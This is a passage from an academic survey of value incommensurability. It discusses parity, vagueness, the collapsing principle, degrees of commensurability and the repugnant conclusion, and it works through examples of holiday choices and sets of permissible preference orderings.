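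The argument works equally well for any other level that is supposed to be clearly within the range. We must therefore either accept that the range has a sharp upper end or give up the claim that anything in it is determinately incommensurable with A. A sharp boundary is hard to believe in, so Broome gives up the incommensurability. Rabinowicz points out that even if the argument succeeds, it excludes only determinate incommensurability, so it might still be indeterminate whether A and B are incommensurable.

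### Counterexamples to the principle

According to the collapsing principle, if it is false that one thing is better than another, it cannot be indeterminate whether the second is better than the first. Carlson published a counterexample in 2004. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, but it certainly does not make anyone a worse one. So it is false that Beth is better than Alf, and indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth.

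Rabinowicz finds the example convincing but notes that it does not fully answer Broome's argument. It is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth or equally good, but the two are commensurable either way. Answering Broome requires a case in which it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another or incommensurable with it. Rabinowicz suggests worlds A and C, which differ only in that C contains an extra person at level 60. The extra person certainly does not make C worse, but it is indeterminate whether they make C better.

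The extension will not persuade anyone who already accepts the collapsing principle, because it relies on the description of A and C that Broome's argument was meant to refute. But anyone who accepts the example of Alf and Beth has already allowed one-sided indeterminacy, and would need a reason to reject it for A and C.

Broome replied in 2009 that Carlson's example assumes what it is supposed to show. The collapsing principle implies that no feature can be indeterminately relevant in this way, and Broome saw no reason to think that any feature is. Constantinescu proposes a less drastic response, restricting the principle to concepts with determinate criteria. He argues that the case of Alf and Beth is indeterminate only because the concept of a good philosopher has no exact criteria. In the cases that interest him, the criteria are settled but their relative weights are vague.

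Neither reply works against a later counterexample that Elson published in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014). Suppose Elson prefers to holiday in large countries, but doesn't care about differences in size among large countries or among countries that are not large. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. The three are equally good destinations for him in all other respects.

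- Ireland is certainly not better than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is better, which is possible only if France is large.
- France is certainly not better than China, but it is indeterminate whether China is better than France. By the collapsing principle, China is better, which is possible only if France is not large.

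The principle thus implies a contradiction if there is even one borderline large country. Size is clearly relevant here, so Constantinescu's restriction does not help. Anyone who denies that there are borderline cases has to give up the view that incommensurability is vagueness.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), Broome accepts that this counterexample shows the principle is not always true. He still thinks it may hold for most ordinary comparisons, because Elson's preference is contrived so that differences in size matter only at one boundary. He also considers a weaker principle, on which x must be better than y or equally good. This principle is compatible with the examples of Alf and Beth and of the three countries, and it would still exclude determinate incommensurability. But Broome sees no independent reason to believe it now that the original has failed. Rabinowicz's description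 of worlds A and C, if it is coherent, is a counterexample to the weaker principle too.

### When it is indeterminate what is permissible

Rabinowicz's 2009 model combines parity with vagueness. The class K contains the permissible preference orderings, but it may be indeterminate which orderings are permissible. K then has several candidates, each corresponding to a way of making "permissible" precise. A value relation holds determinately if it holds on every candidate. If it holds on some candidates but not on others, it is indeterminate whether it holds.

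Suppose the bonus for the Australian trip is now $5,000, which is worth 50 points at the earlier rate of one point per $100. A third traveller, Dev, gives beaches only 20 per cent of the weight.

| | Weight on beaches | Australia | Australia with $5,000 | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70 | 120 | 30 |
| Ben | 30% | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| Dev | 20% | 20 | 70 | 80 |

Ana's and Ben's orderings are clearly permissible, but it is indeterminate whether Dev's weighting is too lopsided to be reasonable. One candidate for K therefore contains only Ana's and Ben's orderings, and the other contains all three.

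Ana and Ben have opposite preferences between South Africa and Australia without the $5,000, so those two trips are on a par on both candidates and therefore determinately on a par. Ana and Ben both prefer Australia with $5,000 to South Africa, so it is better on the first candidate. On the second candidate, the two are on a par because Dev prefers South Africa. It is therefore indeterminate whether Australia with $5,000 is better than South Africa or on a par with it.

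A single set of precisifications could not express this contrast. If the three orderings were three ways of making "better" exact, then in both comparisons it would be indeterminate which trip is better. The combined model has two levels of disagreement. Two things are on a par when the orderings within a candidate disagree about how to rank them, and their relation is indeterminate when the candidates disagree about what it is.

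The added person fits the same pattern. In Rabinowicz's version, one candidate for K contains three orderings that all rank C first but differ on whether A is above B, below it or tied with it. The other candidate adds two more orderings, both with B last. One ties A with C at the top, and the other ranks A above C. A and B are on a par on both candidates, while C is better than A only on the first. For Alf and Beth, some candidates contain only orderings that rank Alf higher, and the others contain only orderings that tie them.

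The model violates the collapsing principle, because on both candidates it is false that South Africa is better than Australia with $5,000, while it is indeterminate whether Australia with $5,000 is better. So one cannot use the model to refute someone who still believes the principle. But the model shows that parity with vague boundaries is consistent unless one adds the principle, so anyone who relies on the principle must now defend it separately.

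Rabinowicz also considers the possibility that preferences themselves are vague. A person's attitude to A and C might permissibly be so unsettled that it is neither true nor false that she prefers C. He argues that this would not make value relations vague, because it would still be clear which attitudes were permissible. It would only add more kinds of permissible attitude, and so value relations beyond the fifteen.

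### Sartre's student changes his mind

Broome's more recent case for vagueness, which does not rely on the collapsing principle, starts from Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who could either stay with his mother or leave for Britain to join the Free French. Suppose that on Monday the student can leave by a fairly safe route, but he decides to stay. By Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. This is worse than leaving by the safe route, which he could have done on Monday.

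If staying is incommensurable with leaving by either route, the student never chose a worse option over a better one, and Broome thinks we may be unable to say that he did anything wrong. We can say that he did if "better" is vague, because any precisification that does not rank the safe route above staying must rank staying above the dangerous route. So on every precisification the student chose the worse option on one of the two days. It is therefore true that he made a mistake, though it may be indeterminate on which day.

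On Rabinowicz's model, one can say that the student did not follow any single permissible ordering. To fit his choices, an ordering would have to rank the dangerous route above staying and staying above the safe route, but everyone ought to prefer the safe route to the dangerous one. Broome replies that the student may have changed his preference overnight. People may do that after reconsidering, so we still have not found a mistake.

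Chang describes the same pattern in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, the collection in which Broome's chapter appears, and draws the opposite conclusion. Someone chooses interior design over banking, and later leaves design for a banking job that is worse than the one she turned down. Chang calls this loss "normative leakage" and thinks it is sometimes perfectly rational. If one option were always at least as good as the other, reasons would settle everything except ties, and people could only discover what they ought to do. Hard choices give them room to commit to something and later change direction, even at some loss. The vagueness view implies that the career changer made a mistake, which Chang counts against it.

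Whether such a person has made a mistake seems to depend on what happened between the two choices. If the student thought again on Monday night and came to care more about liberating France, neither decision seems wrong. If he acted on impulse without reconsidering, he does seem to have made a mistake. The permissible-preferences model can distinguish these cases, since in the first he follows one permissible ordering on Monday and another on Tuesday. On the vagueness view, he made a mistake either way. Broome softens this by allowing that most of the fault may lie in Monday's choice, which the student may regret and want to reverse. This fits someone who regrets having stayed, but not someone who thinks he was right both to stay on Monday and to leave on Tuesday.

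Broome also argues that the case for leaving should grow gradually stronger as the route becomes safer. Vagueness explains this, because a safer route ranks above staying on every precisification on which a more dangerous one does, and on some others as well. He sees no comparable gradation among options that are all determinately incommensurable with staying. But permissible orderings can have the same structure. Every permissible ordering that ranks the more dangerous route above staying also ranks the safer route above staying, and some rank only the safer route above it. This gives a gradation without counting orderings. However, it does not capture Broome's further claim that choosing the safer route is permissible to a higher degree, because if both routes are on a par with staying, taking either is simply permissible.

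### Is parity one relation too many?

Elson rejects the collapsing principle but still defends the vagueness view. He argues that evaluative words are vague anyway, and that their vagueness explains the hard cases without any further relation. Suppose a pauper, a merchant and a king each give £5 a month to charity. The king is stingy and the pauper is not. If the merchant is a borderline case of being rich, he is also a borderline case of being stingy.

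Comparisons become vague when the exchange rate between two features is vague. Elson's example is a choice between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Suppose Florida scores 9 for price and 2 for adventure, and Churchill scores 2 and 6. If price counts half as much as adventure, Churchill wins by 7 to 6.5. If it counts six tenths as much, Florida wins by 7.4 to 7.2. If both rates are admissible, it is indeterminate which holiday is better. A dull, expensive holiday would lose to Churchill at either rate, so the view also explains why many trade-offs have a clear answer.

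This is a strong challenge to Chang, who thinks parity is a basic relation of its own. It is a weaker challenge to Rabinowicz, because anyone who already speaks of required preferences has the concepts that his definition of parity needs. The exchange rate example also fits both views equally well, because the two rates could be two ways of making "better" exact or two ways a person may reasonably weigh price against adventure.

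Chang has long argued that hard cases differ from borderline cases in how we can settle them. If Herbert is borderline bald and two people have to classify him as "bald" or "not bald", they can flip a coin. If they have to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, she thinks that a coin flip would not settle the matter and that people who gave different answers would really disagree.

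Constantinescu replies that a borderline case can feel substantive when something depends on how it is classified. In 1991 the British tax authorities challenged the classification of Jaffa Cakes as cakes, because chocolate-covered biscuits were subject to value added tax and cakes were not. The arguments in court seemed substantive, though Jaffa Cakes were still a borderline case. Elson adds that if two fully informed people agree that neither artist is more creative, it is unclear what they could still disagree about.

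Chang's 2022 chapter answers that the importance of the question is irrelevant. If a teacher arbitrarily declares one of two very different finger paintings more beautiful, how they compare remains an open question, though hardly anything depends on it. Her explanation is that the paintings are on a par, so the declaration is false. But someone who thinks "more beautiful" is vague can say that the declaration only gives the words a sharper meaning for the occasion, and that we can still use them in their ordinary, vague sense. The question would then stay open on either view.

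### What could decide between the readings

Asking people whether one trip is better does little to distinguish parity from vagueness. Someone who answers that neither is better may mean that it is false that either trip is better, or only that she would not assert it of either. It is more useful to ask whether people with opposite preferences must be making a mistake. If Ana and Ben can have opposite preferences without error, as Gert's observation about disagreement suggests, then on the fitting-attitude analysis the trips are on a par. A defender of vagueness has to say that either Ana or Ben is mistaken, and that we hesitate only because there is no fact about which of them it is. This is hard to accept for holidays and careers.

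The argument from mistakes, however, depends on the fitting-attitude analysis. Someone who rejects the analysis can agree that neither Ana nor Ben is in error and still hold that "better" is vague, because on that view a permissible preference can be for the worse thing. Defenders of vagueness could settle the dispute with an independent argument for the weaker collapsing principle, at least for comparisons of value. That principle would exclude every case in which things are determinately on a par and parity has a vague boundary, including Rabinowicz's combined model.

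## Measuring how far the permissible orderings agree

In the model so far, a single dissenting ordering has the same effect as an even split. If K contains a hundred orderings, x is not better than y whether ninety-nine of them rank x above y or only fifty do. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, propose to record the difference. They think that incommensurability comes in degrees, which we notice when we compare things. In their example, Einstein and Bach are incommensurable as geniuses. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, whose range was narrower than Bach's, and easier again to favour him over Schumann. When Einstein is compared with Salieri, he is the greater genius.

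### Almost better

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of orderings in K that rank two items the same way. Hájek and Rabinowicz start with a finite K whose orderings have no gaps or ties, and they define a new relation:

- x is **almost better** than y if almost all the orderings in K, but not all of them, rank x above y.

One item is "almost worse" than another if the other is almost better than it, and two items are almost equally good if almost all orderings tie them. The threshold for "almost all" is a matter of choice. Carlson used "almost better" for a different relation, which depends on how the two items compare with other items and involves no counting.

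Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that if some orderings contain ties, a tie could count half as much as a preference. They leave open what to do about gaps. Counting ties this way can give different cases the same score. If half the orderings rank the trip with the drinks voucher above the trip without it, and the other half tie them, the trip with the voucher scores 75 per cent. It scores the same if three quarters of the orderings rank it higher and a quarter rank it lower, but the two trips are on a par only in this second case. The share can therefore add detail to the fifteen basic relations but cannot replace them.

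### A chain of near-improvements

Betterness is transitive, but almost betterness is not. Suppose there are four options and three permissible orderings:

| Place | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Orderings 1 and 2 rank option 2 above option 1. Orderings 1 and 3 rank option 3 above option 2, and orderings 2 and 3 rank option 4 above option 3. If two thirds of the orderings counts as almost all, each option after the first is almost better than the one before it. But option 4 is worse than option 1, because all three orderings rank it lower.

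Without option 4, this is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Three voters rank three candidates 3-2-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2. Majorities prefer 3 to 2, 2 to 1, and 1 to 3, although no voter's own preferences form a cycle. Placing option 4 directly below option 1 on every ballot makes the paradox sharper, because every voter then prefers 1 to 4.

Two thirds is a low bar for "almost all", but the example works for any higher bar short of unanimity. For n options, where n is at least four, the recipe is as follows:

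1. Set option n aside and rank the others from n − 1 at the top down to 1 at the bottom.
2. Move the top option to the bottom to get a second ordering, and repeat until there are n − 1 orderings.
3. Insert option n directly below option 1 in each of them.

With n options there are n − 1 orderings, and each option now ranks above its predecessor in all but one of them, a share of (n − 2)/(n − 1). With 101 options, that is 99 of the 100 orderings, yet all 100 rank option 1 above option 101.

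No other set of complete orderings that all rank option 1 above option 101 could achieve a share above 99 per cent at every step. Each such ordering must rank at least one option no higher than its predecessor, because otherwise transitivity would place option 101 above option 1. The dissenting shares over the 100 steps therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, an average of at least 1 per cent a step. The same arithmetic limits the error from relying on almost betterness over a short chain. After ten steps at 99 per cent, at least 90 per cent of the orderings still rank the last option above the first.

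### The repugnant conclusion

Hájek and Rabinowicz designed the proposal for a puzzle in population ethics. Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives were barely worth living. An argument he called the Continuum Argument seems to establish this claim. Hedden, in *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, describes a sequence in which each population has ten times as many people as the one before, and each person has 95 per cent of the welfare. Each step looks like an improvement because the loss to each person is small and the gain in numbers is large. After 100 steps, welfare has fallen to about 0.6 per cent of its original level. If each population is better than the one before, the last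 is better than the first, but Parfit thought it was worse.

Parfit's answer was that neighbouring populations may be "imprecisely equal", which Hájek and Rabinowicz take to mean incommensurable. One incommensurable step would not be enough. If all the other steps were improvements and the last population was worse than the first, the population just before the incommensurable step would be better than the first, the first better than the last, and the last better than the population just after the step. By transitivity, the population before the step would be better than the one after it, so the two would not be incommensurable. Two incommensurable steps are enough to avoid this. Parfit suggested at one point that every step might be incommensurable, but Hájek and Rabinowicz find this too radical. It would mean that taking one second of pleasure from everyone's excellent life and adding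 millions more people with such lives never made the world better.

Parfit's answer also leaves it unclear why the steps look like improvements. People hesitate or disagree when they compare Einstein with Bach, but nearly everyone who considers the sequence of populations mistakenly judges each step to be an improvement. Hájek and Rabinowicz's explanation is that each population is either better or almost better than the one before, and when 99 orderings in 100 favour a change, people easily overlook the one that doesn't.

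### Why the orderings need thresholds

The recipe shows that such orderings are possible, but not why anyone would rank populations in that way. Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine four populations of increasing size whose members spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, the saxophonist Kenny G and a local army band. Everyone agrees that the quality of the music declines along the sequence, and that at some point it turns into muzak. Everyone also agrees that no number of lives with muzak makes up for losing real music. They disagree only about where muzak begins:

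- If it begins with the army band, the ranking is Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band.
- If it begins with Kenny G, the ranking is Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G.
- If it begins with Strauss, the ranking is Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss.

These are the three orderings in the table. Each puts the threshold in a different place. On either side of the threshold, a larger population makes up for slightly worse music, and only the step across it is a loss.

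Any complete and transitive ordering that ranks the last population below the first must have a threshold of this kind. Suppose we make each population in the sequence large enough for the ordering to rank it at least as high as the one before, whenever such a size exists.

1. If the ordering ranked every population at least as high as the one before, then by transitivity it would rank the last at least as high as the first. It does not, so at some step it ranks the new population no such way.
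2. The new population's size cannot be the reason, given how we built the sequence. So the ordering ranks no population with that quality of life, however large, as high as the one before.
3. Since the ordering is complete, it ranks the earlier population above all of them.

An ordering could avoid the threshold by having a gap that no increase in size would close. But that gap would need an explanation. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that a person with such a gap might be undecided between several complete orderings, and those would contain thresholds.

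In *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, Rabinowicz argues that the incommensurability between neighbouring populations has to be "persistent". If adding enough people could make the later population better, one could repair the Continuum Argument by adding them. Most incommensurability is not persistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Chang's point that two careers may be on a par, but one becomes better if its salary rises enough. The thresholds also explain why the populations are different. One permissible ordering places a threshold at the step and another does not, and no increase in numbers will make the later population better in the first ordering.

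### Too few thresholds, or too many

Hedden doubts that the permissible orderings look like this. A threshold is plausible if the last population's lives are drab, with nothing in them but muzak. But a life can also be barely worth living because it alternates between wonderful periods and terrible ones. Gradually lengthening the terrible periods can turn excellent lives into lives like these without removing any kind of good. A defender of the threshold could instead place it between great lives and merely good ones, but Hedden finds this less natural than a line between Mozart and muzak.

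There might also be too many thresholds. If it is arbitrary where to divide great lives from good ones, it seems equally arbitrary to use two classes rather than three or ten. In a sequence of four populations, each of the three steps may or may not cross a boundary between classes, which gives eight ways of drawing the boundaries. One of these has no boundaries and would rank the last population highest, so we exclude it. Four of the remaining seven place a boundary at any given step, so each population ranks below its predecessor in four of the seven orderings. Hedden shows that, similarly, in a sequence of any length, each population ranks below the one before it in slightly more than half the orderings. This falls short of "almost all", but it is enough to undermine the explanation of why each step looks like an improvement.

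This objection depends on allowing divisions as fine as the sequence itself. If the orderings have five boundaries on average and the sequence has 100 steps, then on average 95 per cent of the orderings still favour a given step. So Hájek and Rabinowicz can accept several boundaries in each ordering, as long as few orderings have dozens. But they would need a reason to exclude or discount the very fine divisions, and counting orderings does not provide one.

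In Hedden's own picture, the populations get better along the sequence up to a peak and then get worse, and it is indeterminate where the peak is. (Hedden reads the orderings as precisifications of "better", but the argument does not depend on this.) If every ordering is single-peaked in this way, almost betterness is transitive. The two pictures differ most clearly at the end of the sequence. If a single-peaked ordering ranks the last population above its immediate predecessor, it ranks the last population best of all. So if all the orderings rank the last population below the first, they all rank it below its immediate predecessor too. In the recipe with 101 options, 99 per cent of the orderings rank the last option above its immediate predecessor.

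Hedden reports judging that early steps are improvements and late ones are changes for the worse, without being able to say where the change occurs. If we share these judgements, Hájek and Rabinowicz have nothing to explain. Hedden also points to similar puzzles elsewhere. For example, a metal that loses 5 per cent of its resistance to pulling and becomes ten times as resistant to crushing seems stronger, but after many such changes a slight tug would break it. It is easy to believe that the metal's strength peaks at some point, but hard to believe that there is a threshold of pulling resistance below which no gain in crushing resistance could compensate for the loss. But Hedden admits that many of the theories of population that produce a peak imply that it can be better to add one person whose life is not worth living than many people whose lives are.

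### A second route to the same conclusion

In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) raise a different problem by deriving the repugnant conclusion from steps that are harder to reject. Suppose we start with 100 people at welfare level 100.

1. Replace them with 100 people at level 101, and add 1,000 people at level 50, whose lives are well worth living. This seems better.
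2. Replace all of these with 1,100 people at level 60. Total welfare rises and the inequality disappears, so this seems better again.

Repeating the two steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. To stop the argument at step 1, some permissible ordering would have to oppose the change, presumably because of the inequality. Arrhenius and Stefánsson show where this leads. Compare three populations:

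- P has 100 people at level 10.
- Q has 100 people at level 12 and 100 at level 50.
- R has 200 people at level 11.

An ordering that gives so much weight to inequality may rank P above Q, in which case Q is not better than P. R is surely at least as good as P, since it has more people, all equally well off and all better off than anyone in P. But if Q were better than R, it would also be better than P. So Q is not better than R, although the two are the same size and everyone in Q is better off than anyone in R.

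Orderings with thresholds would more naturally count against step 2, because the best lives drop to a lower class. Arrhenius and Stefánsson reply that it would then be hard to avoid saying that no number of gains to the worst off can outweigh a slight loss to one of the best off. This is a serious problem, but it comes from trying to avoid the repugnant conclusion, not from measuring agreement. Arrhenius and Stefánsson accept that degrees of incommensurability may be useful elsewhere.

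### Where the numbers come from

The trouble with measuring agreement is more general, as the two holidays show. Suppose that beaches can permissibly get any weight from 30 to 70 per cent, and that the Australian trip comes with $2,000, worth 20 points. Australia then beats South Africa whenever beaches get more than 40 per cent of the weight. Apart from the tie at exactly 40 per cent, the weightings produce only two orderings of the trips. If we count each ordering once, Australia's share is one half.

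Adding South Africa with a $1,000 bonus to the list creates a third ordering, because this trip beats Australia when beaches get less than 45 per cent. Australia beats plain South Africa in two of the three. With 98 South African trips on the list, each with a different bonus below $6,000, there would be 100 orderings. Australia would beat plain South Africa in 99 of them, and so become almost better, only because the list had got longer.

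The general version of Hájek and Rabinowicz's model lets some permissible orderings count more than others. A measure assigns a weight to each set of orderings. The weights are never negative, they add up when sets do not overlap, and K as a whole has weight 1. One ordering may get more weight than another because it strikes a more reasonable balance between the relevant criteria. The measure has the mathematical form of a probability distribution, but the weights represent how much consideration the orderings deserve, not how likely they are to be correct.

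A measure makes it possible to ignore the length of the brochure, but one still has to choose it. It might seem fair to treat all the permissible weightings of beaches against wildlife alike. The result depends on how one describes them:

| Description of the weighting | Permissible range | Australia wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the weight on beaches | 30 to 70 | above 40 | 75% |
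| Weight on beaches divided by weight on wildlife | 0.43 to 2.33 | above 0.67 | 87.5% |
| Weight on wildlife divided by weight on beaches | 0.43 to 2.33 | below 1.5 | 56% |

All three rows describe the same weightings, but each uses a measure that is uniform on a different scale. K gives no reason to prefer one scale over the others.

Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that the measure comes from our judgements about value. We start with the comparisons we accept and work back to a consistent measure that fits them as well as possible. Several measures may fit equally well, and only what they have in common matters. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare this approach with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which relies on how similar possible worlds are to one another. Lewis worked out the relevant kind of similarity from our judgements about which counterfactuals are true, and philosophers still learned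 something about the logic of counterfactuals from his theory.

This is a fair defence of the logical result, since almost betterness fails to be transitive on a wide range of measures. It is a weaker defence of the claim that we mistake each step between the populations for an improvement because nearly all the orderings favour it. If we chose the weights to fit our sense that each step is nearly an improvement, the high share of orderings favouring the step follows from that sense and cannot explain it.

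### Infinitely many orderings

There are infinitely many possible populations, so K may contain infinitely many orderings, and a share can no longer be a simple proportion. With a measure on K, the four-option example carries over. Each of the three orderings becomes the set of all permissible orderings of the whole domain that rank the four populations in that way, and each set has weight one third. Each population then ranks above its predecessor with weight two thirds, and the first still ranks above the last in every ordering.

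Infinite models rule out the most demanding reading of "almost all", because a set of orderings can have weight 1 without containing every ordering. Suppose the Australian bonus is $4,000, so that Australia beats South Africa on every permissible weighting except the one that gives beaches exactly 30 per cent, which produces a tie. If the measure is spread evenly over the percentages, that weighting has weight zero. If "almost better" required weight 1, it would be transitive, because the dissenting weight would be zero at each step and so would the total over any finite number of steps. The last population could then not be worse than the first, and the puzzle about the populations would return. So the solution requires the dissenting orderings to have positive weight.

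### Should a share guide choice?

Arrhenius and Stefánsson find it plausible that if all the permissible orderings except one rank x above y, we ought to choose x. But then one can restate the Continuum Argument with "more choiceworthy" in place of "better", and almost betterness would no longer block it. Hájek and Rabinowicz could reply that "more choiceworthy" in this sense is not transitive either. That avoids the conclusion about the last population, but it makes the share of orderings that favour an option a poor guide to action. Suppose someone starts with the first of the 101 options and always moves to the next because 99 per cent of the orderings favour it. She will end up with an option that every ordering ranks below the first.

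Choosing among all the options at once would be no easier. In the four-option example, option 2 beats 1, option 3 beats 2, option 4 beats 3, and option 1 beats 4. If a two-thirds majority is enough to rule an option out, this cycle rules out all four. A person, a committee or an AI system that followed the shares would need another rule for cycles, and K does not contain one.

In the analysis itself, shares do not constrain choice. If a preference for y is permissible, a person who has it makes no mistake, however few of the other permissible orderings also rank y above x. This holds even when the weights measure how reasonable the orderings are. It may seem odd to follow a less reasonable ordering when a more reasonable one is available, but if that were a mistake, the less reasonable ordering would not be permissible and so would not belong in K. And if every ordering that ranked y at least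 as high as x were excluded from K for this reason, x would be better than y, not almost better.

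## What a set of orderings adds to a single partial order

Betterness is a single partial order, so the class K of permissible orderings is useful only if it contains information that betterness leaves out. K distinguishes parity from incomparability, but that matters little if required gaps are as rare as they seem. K also specifies which preferences between different pairs are permissible together, and this can change which options a person may choose, even when every permissible ordering is complete.

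### Recovering a partial order

Replacing a partial order with the set of its linear extensions, which are the complete orderings that agree with it, preserves all its information about betterness, because the intersection of those extensions is exactly the original partial order. *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* (Lahiri 2002) gives short proofs of the two theorems behind this result.

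Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that at least one complete ordering agrees with any given partial order. For a finite list of items, one can build such an ordering in layers. The top layer contains every item that nothing is better than, the next contains every item that nothing else remaining is better than, and so on until no items are left. Each item then stands above all the items it is better than, and one can break ties within a layer in any way.

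The second theorem, by Dushnik and Miller (1941), says that these orderings agree on nothing else:

1. Suppose that neither x nor y is better, and that they are not equally good.
2. Add to the partial order the claim that x is better than y. This cannot create a circle, because a circle would have to lead from y back to x by steps of betterness, and then y would already have been better than x.
3. By Szpilrajn's theorem, some complete ordering agrees with the enlarged partial order, and so ranks x above y.
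4. The same reasoning gives an ordering that ranks y above x, so the complete orderings disagree about this pair.

A partial order doesn't determine which set of orderings produced it, because many sets have the same intersection. Three items can form 19 different partial orders. They also have six complete rankings without ties, which can form 63 non-empty sets. For 39 of those sets, the intersection ranks no item above another.

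### Two sets with the same value relations

Rabinowicz gives two of these 39 sets as an example:

| Place | K: 1 | K: 2 | K: 3 | K′: 1 | K′: 2 | K′: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | x | x | z | y | y | z |
| Middle | y | z | y | z | x | x |
| Bottom | z | y | x | x | z | y |

In both sets, every pair of items is of type 6 in the table of fifteen basic relations, which means that some ordering ranks the first item higher, another ranks the second higher, and none ties them or leaves them unranked. K and K′ therefore have exactly the same pairwise value relations. But no ordering in K puts y at the top, and no ordering in K′ puts x at the top. The pairwise relations therefore do not determine whether y or x is the item that nobody with permissible preferences likes best, because that depends on whether K or K′ contains the permissible orderings.

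One might suspect that this depends on an oddity of the example, since neither set permits indifference between items that are on a par. It does not. Suppose that a traveller may give beaches any weight from 30 to 70 per cent, with the rest going to wildlife. As before, Australia scores 100 for beaches and 0 for wildlife, and South Africa scores 0 and 100. The travel agent also offers Kenya, which has some of each. Here are the totals if Kenya scores 45 on both features, and if it scores 55 on both:

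| Weight on beaches | Australia | South Africa | Kenya at 45 | Kenya at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 45 | 55 |

Whether Kenya scores 55 or 45, each pair of trips is of type 7, which means that one may prefer either trip or be indifferent. Kenya is the best trip for anyone who weights the two features about equally if it scores 55, but it is never the best if it scores 45, because either Australia or South Africa gets at least 50 at every weighting. Neither a partial order nor a table of all fifteen relations distinguishes these cases.

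### Linked preferences

K and K′ differ in which preferences a person may hold together. In K, for example, anyone who prefers y to z must also prefer x to y, so a preference about one pair of items can constrain the preference about another.

Some links between preferences follow from betterness. Anyone who prefers Australia without the $100 bonus to South Africa must also prefer Australia with the bonus to South Africa, because the bonus makes the Australian trip better and preferences are transitive. But Monet, Mondrian and Cézanne are all on a par, so no fact about betterness explains why anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian might also have to prefer Cézanne to Mondrian. This requirement excludes only one of the six complete rankings without ties, the one with Monet first, Mondrian second and Cézanne last. If anyone who prefers Cézanne to Mondrian must also prefer Monet to Mondrian, that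 excludes the ranking with Cézanne first, Mondrian second and Monet last. Mondrian is either first or last in each of the four remaining rankings, and every pair of painters is still on a par.

Links can also connect pairs that have no item in common. Consider four more trips:

| Trip | Beaches | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 60 | 0 |
| Botswana | 0 | 80 |
| Barbados | 90 | 0 |
| Namibia | 10 | 60 |

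Fiji ranks above Botswana when beaches get more than about 57 per cent of the weight, and Barbados ranks above Namibia when they get more than about 43 per cent. The two countries in each pair are on a par, since the permissible weights run from 30 to 70 per cent. But anyone who prefers Fiji to Botswana must also prefer Barbados to Namibia. Otherwise she would give beaches more than 57 per cent of the weight in one comparison and at most 43 per cent in the other.

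### Which options may one choose?

Rabinowicz reports a difficulty, pointed out to him by Gert, for the natural view that when all available options are fully comparable, one should choose an optimal option, one that is at least as good as all the others. Of the two trips that differ only in a voucher for free drinks, only the one with the voucher is optimal. Yet a traveller may be indifferent between them, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with such a traveller taking the trip without the voucher.

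When some options are on a par or incomparable, there may be no optimal option at all. Rabinowicz compares four weaker rules, each of which says when a person may choose an option from a given menu:

- **Maximal:** no available option is better.
- **Top in some ordering:** at least one permissible ordering ranks the option at least as high as every other available option.
- **Undominated in some ordering:** at least one permissible ordering ranks no available option above it.
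- **Chang's comparability rule:** the option is comparable with every other available option and worse than none of them. In Rabinowicz's model, this means that for each other option, some permissible ordering ranks the first at least as high.

Any option that is top in some ordering also passes the other three tests, and any option that passes one of the tests is maximal. An option can pass either the undominated rule or Chang's rule without passing the other. If all the permissible orderings are complete, the four rules reduce to two, because being undominated in an ordering is then the same as being top in it, and Chang's rule then permits exactly the maximal options.

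The rules give the following results for the six trips that defeated the weakened range rule, and for the three trips in Cleo's ordering if hers is the only permissible one:

| Rule | The six trips | Cleo's ordering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal | x+, y+ and z | Australia with bonus, South Africa |
| Top in some ordering | x+ and y+ | none |
| Undominated in some ordering | x+ and y+ | Australia with bonus, South Africa |
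| Chang's comparability rule | x+, y+ and z | none |

A finite menu always contains a maximal option and an option that is undominated in some ordering. The other two rules can leave a person with no permissible option, as they do in Cleo's case. That counts against them as general rules, since Cleo still has to go somewhere or stay at home.

Trip z is the difficult case for maximality. The wildlife lover prefers x+ to it, the beach lover prefers y+, and the bargain hunter prefers both. No trip is better than z, because none ranks above it for all three. But a traveller with any of the three permissible orderings prefers some other available trip to z. Rabinowicz doubts that choosing such an option could be justified, and considers this a more serious problem for Chang's rule than the lack of choiceworthy options. Kenya at 45 is in the same position as z.

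A defender of maximality could correctly reply that there is no particular trip one ought to prefer to z, but this does not show that z is a sensible choice for a person deciding for herself. She ought to have one of the three orderings, and each gives her a reason to go elsewhere. The reply is stronger if the orderings belong to different people who have to travel together. Kenya might then be a fair compromise between Ana, who would get little out of South Africa, and Ben, who would get little out of Australia.

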